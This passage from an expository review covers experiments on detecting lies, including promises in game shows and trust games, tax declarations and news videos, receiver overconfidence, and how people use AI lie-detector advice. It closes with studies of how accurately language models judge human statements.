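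These differences do not mean that making someone promise will make her honest. In a trust game, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* found that people who promised were more trustworthy even when their messages never reached the other player. Yet preventing people from promising did not reduce average cooperation. Cooperators were simply more likely to promise, which would also explain why the Dutch host's questions produced so many worthless assurances.

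Viewers of *Golden Balls* make little use of the available information. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, had people watch 20 clips and predict whether contestants would split or steal the prize. They measured performance by the chance that a viewer rates a random splitter as more likely to split than a random stealer. Guessing gives 0.50, and viewers scored 0.54, even when they learned the contestant's actual choice after each prediction. An algorithm scored 0.71 using facial expressions, voice, words, the size of the prize and the kind of promise the contestant made.

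### Promises in handwritten notes

Faces and voices may distract people from what a speaker is committing to. Chen and Houser (2016), in *Promises and lies*, removed both by using handwritten notes. Their game has three players:

1. A and B can form a partnership. If they don't, each gets $5.
2. If they do, B can stay with A, and both get $10. B can also secretly turn to C in the hope of earning more.
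3. C then either cooperates with B, in which case A does not find out, or takes everything and leaves A and B with nothing.

C always wants B to come, but a selfish C would then take everything, so a B who expects this should stay with A. However, C could first send B a note. Without notes, 24% of Bs turned to C. With notes, 68% did in one version of the game and 52% in another, in which B had already written to A.

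Chen and Houser then showed 80 of C's notes to 93 students who had not played. Each student read either the 20 notes from the first version or the 60 from the second. They classified each note as a promise or empty talk and guessed whether its writer had cooperated, earning money for correct guesses.

| Cue | Effect on readers' trust | Relation to writers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Note contains a promise | Much more trust | Writers cooperated more often |
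| Note is longer | More trust | No reliable relation after adjustment |
| Promise mentions money | No clear effect | Writers broke the promise more often |
| Promise uses "we" or "us" | No clear effect | Writers broke it more often, but not significantly so after adjustment |

Readers used only the first cue correctly, trusting 71% of promises and 28% of empty talk. Of the writers who promised, 58% cooperated, compared with 33% of the others. Readers were also about 3 percentage points more likely to trust a promise for every ten extra words, but broken promises were longer on average than kept ones (18 words versus 13). Detail is a better cue in accounts of past events than in promises about the future.

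The most useful cue that readers missed was whether a promise mentioned money. Writers kept 7 of the 22 promises that mentioned it and 29 of the 40 that didn't. Chen and Houser suggest that talk of money makes people see an exchange as business and think about their own interests. The finding may not hold in other games. In *Golden Balls*, contestants who said that half the jackpot was enough for them were neither more nor less likely to split.

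The words "we" and "us" are a more plausible link between the two sets of findings. In Chen and Houser's data, they appeared in 58% of broken promises and 22% of kept ones, and in *Golden Balls*, statements about both players splitting were uninformative. A promise about what "we" will do may be easier to break because it depends partly on the other person. However, Chen and Houser's sample of 62 promises is too small to settle this.

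### Recognising promises and recognising lies

Readers guessed correctly about 56% of the time. To convert this into a detection gap, let q be the share of writers who cooperated and p the share that readers trusted. A reader who cannot tell them apart will be right by chance with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and

D = (share judged correctly − share expected by chance) / 2q(1 − q)

Across all notes, q was 0.53 and p was 0.61, so chance accuracy is 51% and D is about 0.11. For promises alone, readers were right 53% of the time, the same as chance, so D is about 0. Readers could not tell true promises from false ones, so their entire advantage with promises came from noticing that a writer had made one.

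The same distinction applies to the television shows, where observers could learn from the kind of promise a player made without being able to spot a false one. A simple rule based only on what players said would have outperformed people's overall impressions in all three games:

| Game | People's D | Rule | D from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch show | 0.07 | Trust only volunteered promises | 0.41 |
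| *Golden Balls* | About 0.08 | Trust only "I will split" | About 0.18 |
| Handwritten notes | 0.11 | Trust only promises | 0.17 |

In the Dutch show, for example, 33 of the 59 finalists who shared had volunteered a promise (56%), compared with 12 of the 79 who grabbed (15%), a gap of 0.41. The rules have an unfair advantage because they come from the same data they are predicting. The figure for the notes is also too uncertain to show that the rule predicts better than the readers do.

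Rules like these could also stop working once people know about them. A player who wants to take the whole prize and knows that observers trust volunteered promises has an incentive to volunteer one. Such promises remain a useful cue only if enough people dislike making false ones. Already, about a third of the *Golden Balls* contestants who said "I will split" went on to steal.

### Faces, short videos and conversation

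Some researchers have reported better predictions after live conversation. In a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank and colleagues, groups of three talked for 30 minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and their predictions of one another's choices were 11 percentage points more accurate than chance. By the formula above, this is a detection gap of at least 0.22. Belot and colleagues object that participants could have done just as well by always predicting the more common choice. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to maximize correct predictions. But always giving the same answer produces a detection gap of zero, so the participants may still have been able to tell cooperators from defectors.

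Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies, combined the results with all known replications, and confirmed that people can predict one another's choices after a brief interaction. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) reached the opposite conclusion about small talk in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*. The topic of conversation may explain the difference. People in Frank's experiment knew which game they would play and could make promises about it, whereas small talk gives defectors no occasion to make or avoid a promise.

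An experiment by Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and Hanaki (2019), in *Preferences for observable information in a strategic setting*, supports this explanation. They had 132 people predict whether players in an earlier trust game had been trustworthy. Some saw a photograph of the player, others a video of the player reading from a printer manual, and others a video of the player addressing the people who would decide whether to trust them. Only the last kind of video improved predictions. What players said in it was informative, since 71% of those who promised to be trustworthy were, compared with 50% of those who made no promise.

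People do not fully recognise how little the other material helps. In a second experiment, Zylbersztejn and colleagues asked 145 people how much money they would accept instead of making a prediction. Judging by their answers, people valued even the photograph and the neutral video. They valued the useful video most, but overestimated its worth.

Evidence on faces alone is mixed. Schniter and Shields (2024) report that people around the world who judged players from photographs or short videos predicted cooperative behaviour better than chance. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) tested still images and concluded that facial cues play a "limited and nuanced" role. Zylbersztejn and colleagues also describe a 2013 study in which people detected trustworthiness from closely cropped faces but not from ordinary passport-style photographs, which include hair and clothing. If faces carry a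 signal, irrelevant details seem to hide it easily.

### What written text can reveal

A written message preserves most of what proved useful in these games: whether the sender made a promise, how firmly she worded it and whether she was answering a question. It leaves out the face and voice, but observers learned little from those. The main exception would be the Columbo effect, if it is real, because readers of a transcript cannot tell honest finalists from dishonest ones when all of them answer the host with the same "yes".

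A series of messages can reveal more than a single note, because a reader can notice changes. In the strategy game Diplomacy, players form alliances through conversation and often betray them later. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) identified subtle changes in how allies wrote to each other before one betrayed the other. A computer model that used these changes predicted imminent betrayals better than the players did.

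Promises may be less informative when people play together repeatedly, because defectors risk retaliation and most players cooperate anyway. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma games in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people playing against other people cooperated after 84.6% of the messages in which they made a promise. This was 6.5 percentage points more than after other messages, a difference that could be due to chance.

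## Other experiments on hidden facts with money at stake

Several other economic experiments have tested whether people can detect lies about hidden facts with money at stake. In most of them, receivers did worse than the buyers in Belot and van de Ven's card game, who had a detection gap of 0.12. In two experiments on tax declarations, receivers did slightly worse than they would have by guessing.

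### Real and invented news

In *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) recruited about 3,500 receivers. Each sender made two 30-second videos describing what was on a screen. For one video, the screen showed a headline and photograph from the front page of the *New York Times*, and for the other it was blank. Senders earned $10 if a receiver believed they were looking at real news. They earned nothing if they admitted that the screen was blank, so nearly all of them made up a story.

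In the first experiment, 572 receivers each watched the same 20 videos, made by 10 senders, and could earn $5 for judging a randomly selected one correctly. In the second, 1,056 receivers each watched eight of 84 videos made by 42 other senders, and could earn $1.

| Experiment | Accuracy | True videos believed | False videos believed | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, receivers did not know the mix | 50.4% | 47% | 47% | 0.01 |
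| First, receivers knew that half were true | 51.2% | 51% | 49% | 0.02 |
| Second | 53.2% | 55% | 48% | 0.06 |

Accuracy was significantly above 50% only in the second experiment. Receivers who knew that half the videos were true were more trusting than those who did not know this, but not significantly more accurate. The usual truth bias was weak or absent, perhaps because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told all receivers that the senders earned money by convincing viewers.

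Using face-analysis software and transcripts, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that receivers often read cues in the wrong direction. When a sender used one standard deviation more words, receivers were 7 percentage points more likely to believe the video, but the video was 9 points less likely to be true. Receivers were also 15 points more likely to believe women than men, although both told the truth equally often.

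These results seem to conflict with Hartwig and Bond's lens-model finding that people's intuitions mostly follow the right cues, and with the evidence that detail is a sign of honesty. The task may explain the difference. Honest senders had to describe an unfamiliar picture on the spot, while senders with a blank screen could say whatever came to mind. One honest sender said little more than that a man was sitting on a bench near some cactuses.

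Serra-Garcia and Gneezy calculate that receivers who weighted the cues correctly would have been right 60% of the time. This is weak evidence that the videos contained usable cues, because they fitted a formula with 16 measures to only 102 videos and then tested it on the same videos. Such a formula would classify more than half of the videos correctly even if none of the measures were related to lying. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest testing the cues on new videos.

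### Which videos people pass on

In a third experiment, 755 receivers each watched eight videos, half of them lies, and chose one to share with a second receiver. The second receiver saw a title and a still image from each video, learned which one the first receiver had shared, and picked four to watch and judge. In one version, the first receiver earned a bonus if the second watched the shared video and it was true. In the other, the first receiver earned a bonus if the second watched the shared video and believed it.

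Lies made up 62% of the shared videos in the first version and 58% in the second. Participants had judged about nine in ten of the videos they shared to be true. They may have chosen lies because the lies were more interesting. When 200 other people picked the most interesting of eight videos, they chose a lie 61% of the time.

Sharing made the second receivers more trusting but no better at detecting lies. Those who knew nothing about sharing believed about half the videos. Those who knew that someone had earned money for sharing a true video believed 67% of the shared lies and 67% of the shared truths. Part of this increase came from which videos people shared, but sharing also raised belief in the same video by about 8 percentage points. When the bonus was for sharing a believable video, sharing had no clear effect on belief in the same video.

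The third experiment used only eight lies and eight truths, so a few entertaining lies could account for much of the preference for lies. The effect on trust still matters for buyers who rely on recommendations. A recommendation shows that someone else believed the seller, which is useful only if that person could judge the seller better than chance.

### False tax declarations

Other economists studied lies that carry a penalty. In a game in Munich, players with a high income of 1,000 points owed 200 in tax, and players with a low income of 400 owed nothing. Each player met face to face with a student acting as a tax officer and declared an income. High earners who told the truth kept 800 points. High earners who claimed a low income kept 1,000 unless they were audited. An audit always revealed the truth, and they then paid the tax plus a fine of 100 or 300.

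If the probability of an audit is *a*, a high earner who lies can expect

1,000 − 300*a* with the low fine, or 1,000 − 500*a* with the high fine

A player who cares only about average earnings should therefore lie if *a* is below 2/3 with the low fine, or below 2/5 with the high one. Of the players who claimed a low income, the half who seemed most dishonest to the officers were audited. With the high fine, a liar who looked no more honest than average would lose money, so only people who expected to look honest had a reason to lie.

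In *Deception Detection and the Role of Self-Selection*, Konrad, Lohse and Qari (2013) showed recordings of these declarations to 231 students in Berlin. Each student judged 40 people who claimed a low income, half of whom were lying. Students earned €5 for each correct answer among five selected at random. They caught 47.7% of lies told under the low fine and 45.3% of those told under the high fine. Overall, they called honest people dishonest about 5 percentage points more often than liars.

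Konrad and colleagues' explanation is that poor liars choose to tell the truth. In a later article, *Deception choice and self-selection*, Konrad, Lohse and Qari (2014) report that people who look honest to others are more likely to under-report their income, especially when fines are high, and that people seem to know how honest they look. A conference version, *Deception Choice and Audit Design*, concludes that tax authorities should choose whom to audit at random rather than leave it to officers' discretion.

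However, the evidence that receivers do worse than chance is weak. When Konrad and colleagues allowed for differences between videos, the 5-point deficit was significant only at the 10% level. The recordings showed different people lying and telling the truth, so the liars may have looked more honest by chance.

In *Do Individuals Put Effort into Lying?*, Dwenger and Lohse (2016) avoided this problem by using recordings of 48 people who had each claimed a low income honestly at least once and dishonestly at least once. The 380 receivers each watched one video of every person and earned money for correct answers. Of their 18,240 judgments, 49.7% were correct. They believed 51.6% of the lies and 51.0% of the truths, a gap of −0.01. Most of the deficit found in the earlier study disappeared when the same people told both the lies and the truths.

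Dwenger and Lohse nevertheless argue that some people work hard to make their lies convincing. They divided the 48 people by how honest they looked when telling the truth:

| Appearance when honest | Believed when honest | Believed when lying |
|---|---|---|
| Less honest half | 40% | 46% |
| More honest half | 63% | 58% |

*Do individuals successfully cover up their lies?* (Dwenger and Lohse, 2019), the published article, reports that the less honest-looking half became up to 14% more believable when lying. But the table would look much the same if nobody tried to appear more honest. People who happen to look unusually shifty or unusually honest in one video will usually look more normal in the next. The gain in the less honest-looking half and the loss in the other half almost cancel out, as one would expect if chance caused both.

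Dwenger and Lohse also found that people looked less truthful if an audit had just exposed them as liars, although receivers did not know about the audit. They suggest that getting caught damages a liar's self-confidence.

### Signals that receivers miss

Receivers may fail to detect deception because there is no useful signal, or because they do not notice or use one. *An Experiment on the Hypothesis of Involuntary Truth-Signalling in Bargaining* (Ockenfels and Selten, 1998) tested the idea that people cannot help revealing whether they are sincere. Pairs of students had up to ten minutes to agree how to split 30 German marks. Each student had privately rolled a die that determined whether they had to pay 12 marks in costs out of their share. Players with costs had a good reason to ask for a larger share, but players without costs could claim to have them. Another 88 students watched live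 and competed for prizes by guessing who had costs.

The onlookers were right 55.2% of the time. With equal weight on players with and without costs, the published data imply an accuracy of about 54% and a detection gap of 0.08, the same as in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. But Ockenfels and Selten argue that the onlookers did not get their information about costs from faces or voices. Nine of the ten players who reached agreement within half a minute had no costs, as did all five who accepted less than half the money. Onlookers usually guessed "no costs" for both groups. Excluding these players, the onlookers were right only 44.5% of the time.

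That last figure understates the onlookers' accuracy. It leaves out the five players who accepted a smaller share, whom the onlookers mostly judged correctly, but includes their five partners, whom the onlookers mostly misjudged. The onlookers usually assumed that a player who got more than half had costs, but only one of these partners did. If the partners are also left out, accuracy is about 49%. The onlookers therefore seem to have learned nothing from the players' manner, but there is little sign that it misled them.

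The results for claims about costs went in the same direction. Twelve players truthfully said they had costs, and twelve others falsely said they did. Onlookers believed 47% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. With so few claims, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Eye movements may contain information that receivers cannot normally see. In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), a sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number and earned most by matching the secret one. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice equaled the secret number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which both players knew. For example, if the secret number and the bias were both 2, a receiver who chose 4 earned about 57 points instead of 110, while the sender earned 110.

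With a bias of 2, the theory of cheap talk predicts that messages will carry no information. But receivers' choices had a correlation of about 0.3 with the secret number, because many senders did not exaggerate as much as they could have. Senders' pupils, measured with an eye tracker, widened more when they told bigger lies, perhaps from guilt or mental effort. Senders also spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number.

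Wang and colleagues estimate that receivers could have earned 16% to 21% more, about 60% of the largest possible improvement, by combining the messages with data on where senders looked. The estimate relies mainly on which payoffs senders looked at, and receivers had no access to the eye-tracking data, so it does not show what people could achieve by watching pupils.

Small facial movements may also reveal lies. In *Lie to my face* (2021), Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues seated 40 people in pairs, face to face. The sender heard one of two short words and then said either that word or the other one. Receivers caught lies about as often as they would have by guessing, whether or not they could earn money for being right. A computer classifier that used electrical signals from the sender's cheek and eyebrow muscles was right 73% of the time. But the researchers trained it separately on each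 sender's known lies and truths, which a buyer meeting a new seller would not have.

### Why buyers in the card game did better

The results are easier to compare on a single scale:

| Experiment | Setting | Sender's wording | Senders | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belot and van de Ven, card game | In person | Free | 155 | 0.12 |
| Ockenfels and Selten, onlookers | In person | Free | 48 | 0.08 |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, second news experiment | Video | Free | 42 | 0.06 |
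| Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, later news experiment | Video | Free | 100 | 0.04 |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, first news experiment | Video | Free | 10 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Dwenger and Lohse, tax | Video | Scripted | 48 | −0.01 |
| Konrad and colleagues, tax | Video | Scripted | 80 | −0.05 |

Seeing senders in person does not seem to explain the two highest gaps, although both come from experiments in which receivers did so. Shuster and colleagues' receivers sat opposite the senders and did no better than chance at catching lies. Ockenfels and Selten's players also guessed whether their partners had costs, and their detection gap was about −0.01, though from only 48 guesses. The onlookers' advantage came from the terms of the deal and how quickly the players reached it, both of which the onlookers could have learned from a written record.

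Knowing the sender's incentive does not explain the differences either, because receivers in the news experiments knew that senders earned money by convincing them, and buyers in the card game knew that sellers wanted them to choose red.

The consequences of failing to convince may matter more. In the card game, 19% of buyers chose red even after a black recommendation, so a seller earned more by lying if she could get more than 19% to believe her, which gave even very poor liars a reason to try. In the tax game with the high fine, a liar needed to keep the risk of an audit below 40%, so poor liars did better to tell the truth. This could make detection harder in the tax game, but not in the news experiments, where admitting that the screen was blank paid nothing.

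The small number of senders may be enough to explain the first news experiment's result. With the 8-point spread among senders in Levine, Daiku and Masip's data, choosing only 10 senders typically shifts average accuracy by 8/√10 ≈ 2.5 points, so an experiment with a true average of 54% could easily produce 50% or 51%. With Dwenger and Lohse's 48 senders, the typical shift is only about 1.2 points, so the chance selection of senders is unlikely to explain the whole difference between their 49.7% and the card game's 56%.

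Wording may also explain part of the difference. Dwenger and Lohse point out that their declarations lasted about 20 seconds and followed a strict script, whereas sellers in the card game could say what they liked. Speaking time cannot be the main difference, because the card-game sellers had only 10 seconds in the version without questions. But liars who choose their own words have more chances to make a mistake. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that receivers learn more from speech than from appearance.

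None of these experiments varied the penalty for failed lies, the freedom of wording and the setting one at a time, so the explanations remain tentative. For a buyer, the small size of all the gaps matters more than the differences between the experiments.

### Overconfident receivers

People generally overestimate their ability to detect lies. *Face-to-Face Lying* (Elaad and Gonen-Gal, 2022) reports that people rate themselves above average at detecting lies but no better than average at telling them. Such ratings are hard to check because people may have different ideas of what counts as average.

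Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a stricter test. After every few videos, they asked receivers how many of their answers were right and paid them for a correct estimate. In the first two experiments, men estimated that they were right 67% of the time and women 64%, but they were actually right 53% and 52% of the time. When receivers in the first experiment compared themselves with other participants, about four in five placed themselves in the top half and fewer than 2% in the bottom quarter. Receivers who were better at the task did not give higher estimates.

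Overconfidence of this kind doesn't mean that confidence is useless. An overconfident receiver can still be right more often when she feels sure than when she doesn't, as in this invented example:

| How she feels | Judgments | Expects to get right | Gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 25 | 20 (80%) | 15 (60%) |
| Unsure | 75 | 45 (60%) | 41 (55%) |
| All | 100 | 65 | 56 |

She overestimates her accuracy in every row, by the difference between the last two columns. Her calibration, the match between her confidence and how often she is right, is therefore poor. Her confidence is still a useful guide because of the difference between the first two rows of the last column, so she would do better to act only on the judgments she feels sure about.

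Evidence is mixed on whether people are more accurate when they are more confident. In the card game, the most confident quarter of choices were right almost 60% of the time, compared with 56% overall. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no such advantage when they let receivers choose the videos they most wanted to bet on, three in the first experiment and one in the second. Receivers were right in 48% to 51% of these bets, no more often than for the other videos.

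One possible reason is that the news videos included fewer transparent liars than the card game. Another is that receivers in the news experiments felt surest when they mistook signs of lying for signs of honesty, or the reverse. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's results do not show which explanation is right.

Overconfidence can be costly even if it does not affect any single judgment, because it makes checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose a buyer earns €20 for choosing the right product and nothing otherwise, and can pay to find out which one it is. If she expects to be right 65% of the time without checking, she expects to earn €13 and will pay at most €7 for the information. If she is actually right only 53% of the time, she will earn €10.60 on average without checking, so the information is worth €9.40. At a price of €8, she would rely on her own judgment when she ought to check.

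## Judging lies with advice from an AI system

Overconfidence can also lead a buyer to reject good advice. Suppose a computer system predicts which sellers are lying. To benefit from it, the buyer has to judge how far to trust both the system and the seller. In several experiments that put people in this position, those advised by a good algorithm usually did worse than if they had copied it.

### A good adviser and a poor one

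In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people predictions from what they described as an AI lie detector. Each person read ten written accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. The researchers generated the predictions from the right answers, without an AI system, so that they were 89% accurate for one group and 54% accurate for the other. They told each group the accuracy of the predictions it saw.

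Each prediction appeared on a slider from "lie" to "truth", with positions near the ends showing more confidence, and participants answered on a similar slider. Researchers compare these graded answers using the AUC ("area under the curve"), as in the *Golden Balls* study. Here, the AUC is the chance that a random lie is rated closer to "lie" than a random true statement is, so guessing gives 0.5.

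| Adviser's stated accuracy | Adviser's AUC | AUC of the people it advised |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the good adviser would have done much better by copying its judgments. People with the poor adviser did about as well as the adviser, since the difference between 0.54 and 0.57 was not significant.

The experiment had no group without advice, but Bond and DePaulo's average d′ of 0.24 for unaided receivers corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. People with the poor adviser therefore seem to have done about as well as they would have alone. Relative to that baseline, the good adviser raised people's AUC from 0.57 to 0.76, a little over half of the improvement available.

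An AUC of 0.76 means that people ranked a random lie and a random truth in the right order 76% of the time. It does not mean that they judged 76% of statements correctly, although *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes it as a detection rate of 76%. The AUC does show that people overturned some of the good adviser's verdicts. A receiver who kept every verdict and changed only how sure she seemed would have an AUC of at least 0.79. In a random pair of one lie and one truth, the adviser classifies both correctly with probability 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79, and she would then rank that pair correctly. If people overturned right and wrong verdicts equally often, a rough calculation suggests that they overturned about one in six.

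### Which advice people rejected

People's answers were further from the AI system's advice when it predicted a lie than when it predicted honesty. The table gives the average distance between the advice and people's answers, with all answers on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

| | Average after "lie" | Average after "truth" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | 25 | 75 | 50 |
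| People with the 89% adviser | 42 | 72 | 30 |
| People with the 54% adviser | 47 | 67 | 20 |

People took some account of the adviser's accuracy, but much less than they should have. An adviser that is right 54% of the time gives people almost no reason to change their minds, yet its predictions were associated with a difference of 20 points. The good adviser's predictions deserved far more weight but were associated with a difference of only 30 points.

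The experiment was also an easy test of whether people can recognise a good adviser, because they knew the adviser's accuracy from the start. They never learned which predictions were right, so the experiment does not show whether they could have worked out that accuracy themselves.

Loconte and colleagues expected people to follow the good adviser more closely when it was more confident. Instead, people's answers were further from confident predictions than from hesitant ones, especially when the prediction was "lie". Part of this difference probably comes from measuring distance, which can grow with the adviser's confidence even when people ignore the advice. A receiver who always answers 55 is 10 points away from a hesitant "lie" at 45 and 50 points away from a confident one at 5. How often people overturned the adviser's verdicts at each level of confidence would be a better measure of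 rejection.

The researchers also assigned confidence levels at random, so high-confidence predictions were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. Giving high-confidence predictions no extra weight therefore did not make people less accurate, though they could not have known this.

People may have resisted the advice because they thought they were better than the adviser. After the task, they compared themselves with it on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). Even those with the 89% adviser gave an average rating of 6.0, slightly in their own favor. People who rated themselves more highly also departed further from the advice (a correlation of 0.34).

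Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to accuse others because a false accusation has harmful social consequences. But nobody in this experiment suffered from an accusation, and participants earned £1.80 whatever they answered. An ordinary truth bias would produce the same pattern without any concern for the accused.

A 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere gave a similar result with a real algorithm. The algorithm was right 69% of the time, but when people could adjust or overrule its predictions, accuracy fell to about chance. People have to know when an algorithm is wrong to improve on its predictions. This is hard in lie detection because they have little information of their own to check the predictions against. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that fits this account. It found that combining people with AI tended to help in tasks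 where people were better than the AI and to do harm where the AI was better.

### When people have to ask for advice

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people can choose whether to consult an algorithm, as they often can in everyday life. Senders wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and could earn £2 if a receiver believed them. The researchers trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to tell the statements apart. It classified 67% correctly, recognising 81% of lies but only 53% of truths, a detection gap of 0.34.

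In May 2023, 2,040 receivers each judged one statement and earned £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the sender the bonus. Some judged without an algorithm, and some always saw an algorithm's prediction. Others could buy the prediction for £0.05, but it was available to only half of them. Those in the other half who asked for it were told it was unavailable and got their money back.

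| Access to the algorithm | Accused the sender of lying | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 46% |
| Could ask, but never received it | 23% | 48% |
| Could ask and receive it | 32% | 51% |
| Always received it | 30% | 56% |

Only about 32% of receivers asked for the AI system's prediction. Those who received it usually followed it, accusing the sender 85% of the time when the prediction was "lie" and 6% of the time when it was "truth". Those who asked but did not receive it accused the sender 28% of the time, not significantly more than the 21% among receivers who did not ask, so the people who asked were not simply more suspicious to begin with.

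Following this algorithm's advice meant catching more liars but also accusing more honest senders. Without it, receivers accused about 16% of liars and 23% of honest senders. The algorithm's error rates and buyers' responses to its advice suggest that buyers would accuse about 70% of liars and 43% of honest senders.

Receivers who saw the prediction without asking for it followed 87% of "truth" predictions but only 40% of "lie" predictions. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people follow advice more readily when it does not require an accusation. However, receivers without an algorithm already believed 81% of statements. Compared with that baseline, "truth" predictions raised belief by only 6 percentage points and "lie" predictions raised accusations by 21, so "lie" predictions had more influence by this measure.

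Accuracy was significantly above 50% only when everyone received the prediction. An earlier version of the study, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), attributes the lack of improvement when advice was optional to low demand for predictions. The figures partly support this, since the 160 receivers who bought a prediction were right 58% of the time, compared with 47% for the 350 who did not.

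But the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. If receivers could not detect lies on their own, the way they responded to the predictions would give an expected accuracy of about 54% with optional advice and 55% with compulsory advice. The actual figures were 51% and 56%, and chance could explain the differences. The two forms of advice may have worked about equally well, because people who would not have asked for a prediction seem to have largely ignored the ones they were given.

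One would expect low demand from overconfident people. Raising the chance of being right from 50% to 67% is worth about £0.085 when a correct answer pays £0.50, which is more than the £0.05 the advice cost. But a receiver who thinks she will be right more than 57% of the time without help should not buy the advice, even if she knows exactly how good the algorithm is. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's news experiments, people expected to be right about 65% of the time. Here, receivers were more likely to ask for advice if they thought the algorithm was better than they were, but their estimates of its overall accuracy made no significant difference.

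### When the advice comes first

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed in the 2025 published version of their *Golden Balls* study that whether people use advice also depends on when they see it. They trained an algorithm on 302 contestants and tested it on 128 others. It correctly predicted 65.6% of the contestants' choices, while viewers predicted 53.5%.

In a further experiment, 597 viewers watched the same 20 clips. Some saw an algorithm's flags on four of them, two marking the contestant as very likely to steal and two as very likely to split. Three of the four flags were right, but viewers did not know how accurate they were. One group saw each flag before the clip and another saw it afterwards. The column for viewers without flags covers the clips that the algorithm would have flagged.

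| | No flags | Flag after clip | Flag before clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "split" flag | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "steal" flag | 44% | 53% | 65% |
| Correct predictions, "split" flag | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Correct predictions, "steal" flag | 41% | 47% | 61% |

Early flags had much more influence than late flags, even though both contained the same information. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias. People who see the flag first look for evidence that supports it, while people who see the clip first defend their existing opinion. When viewers explained how they had judged flagged clips, 71% of those with early flags described following the algorithm at least partly, compared with 35% of those with late flags.

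Both groups thought that about 62% of "split" flags and just under 60% of "steal" flags were right, so the difference did not come from a better opinion of the algorithm. Both underestimated it, as the true figures were 79% and 64% across all the contestants for whom it made such strong predictions. How much people relied on the algorithm depended on when they saw its flags, not on its quality, so early flags would presumably make people follow a bad algorithm more closely too.

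Even viewers with early flags judged only 64% of flagged clips correctly, though they would have got 75% right by copying the flags. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only eight clips carried flags. The group with early flags was also three percentage points more accurate on clips without flags, probably by luck.

### How well AI systems detect human lies

Real systems are rarely as accurate as the 89% adviser that Loconte and colleagues invented. The best results come from classifiers trained on labelled lies and truths of the kind they will later judge, which average 74.4% accuracy in Loconte and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis. Newer methods have not clearly raised that average. After adjusting for differences between studies, accuracy was 79% for large language models, 80% for simpler statistical methods, and 83% for smaller language models such as BERT. Only 12 reports covered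 large language models, and the examples given are older ones such as GPT-4.5 and Llama 2.

The average may also overstate the classifiers' accuracy. Classifiers scored about five percentage points lower on datasets they weren't trained on, and researchers tested only 24% of the models this way. A buyer listening to an unfamiliar seller would need a system that works on new material. Also, only 12% of reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

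Chatbots that judge statements without such training have done worse. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged between 67% and 99% of statements true, depending on the model and the instructions, while people judged 59% to 64% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that models that work through a problem before answering were less biased towards judging statements true than other models, but more biased than people. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 recognised true statements well but lies poorly.

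Other material produced the opposite bias. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of gemini-1.5-flash, a small Google model from 2024. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, for people talking about their feelings towards friends. It labelled as liars more than three-quarters of the people whom an interviewer had questioned about cheating. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that in one study the model caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths, a detection gap of only 0.05. With a realistic mix of mostly honest people, it was right only 15.9% of the time on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy.

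Michigan State University (2025) says this research involved more than 19,000 AI participants. All of them were the same model playing different characters, so the large number does not show that the results apply to other models.

In 2026, Markowitz and Levine tested four models: OpenAI's gpt-4o, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash. The models judged 700 written statements and transcripts, each time following instructions based on one of seven theories of deception. In half of the 39,200 judgments, they also received relevant passages from the theory's main publications. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

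The similarity between these figures and the human average overstates the models' ability. True statements made up 59% of the material, so a judge who believed everything would have been right 59% of the time. Accuracy also varied with the material. With instructions to look for details and complications, but no passages, the models correctly classified 71% of hotel reviews, 56% of courtroom statements and 52% of opinions about friends. These three collections contained almost equal numbers of lies and truths.

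The choice of theory mainly changed how often the models labeled statements as lies. With instructions based on Levine's truth-default theory, they labeled 89% of truths and 87% of lies as true. With instructions to look for details that someone could check, they correctly labeled 78% of lies but only 39% of truths.

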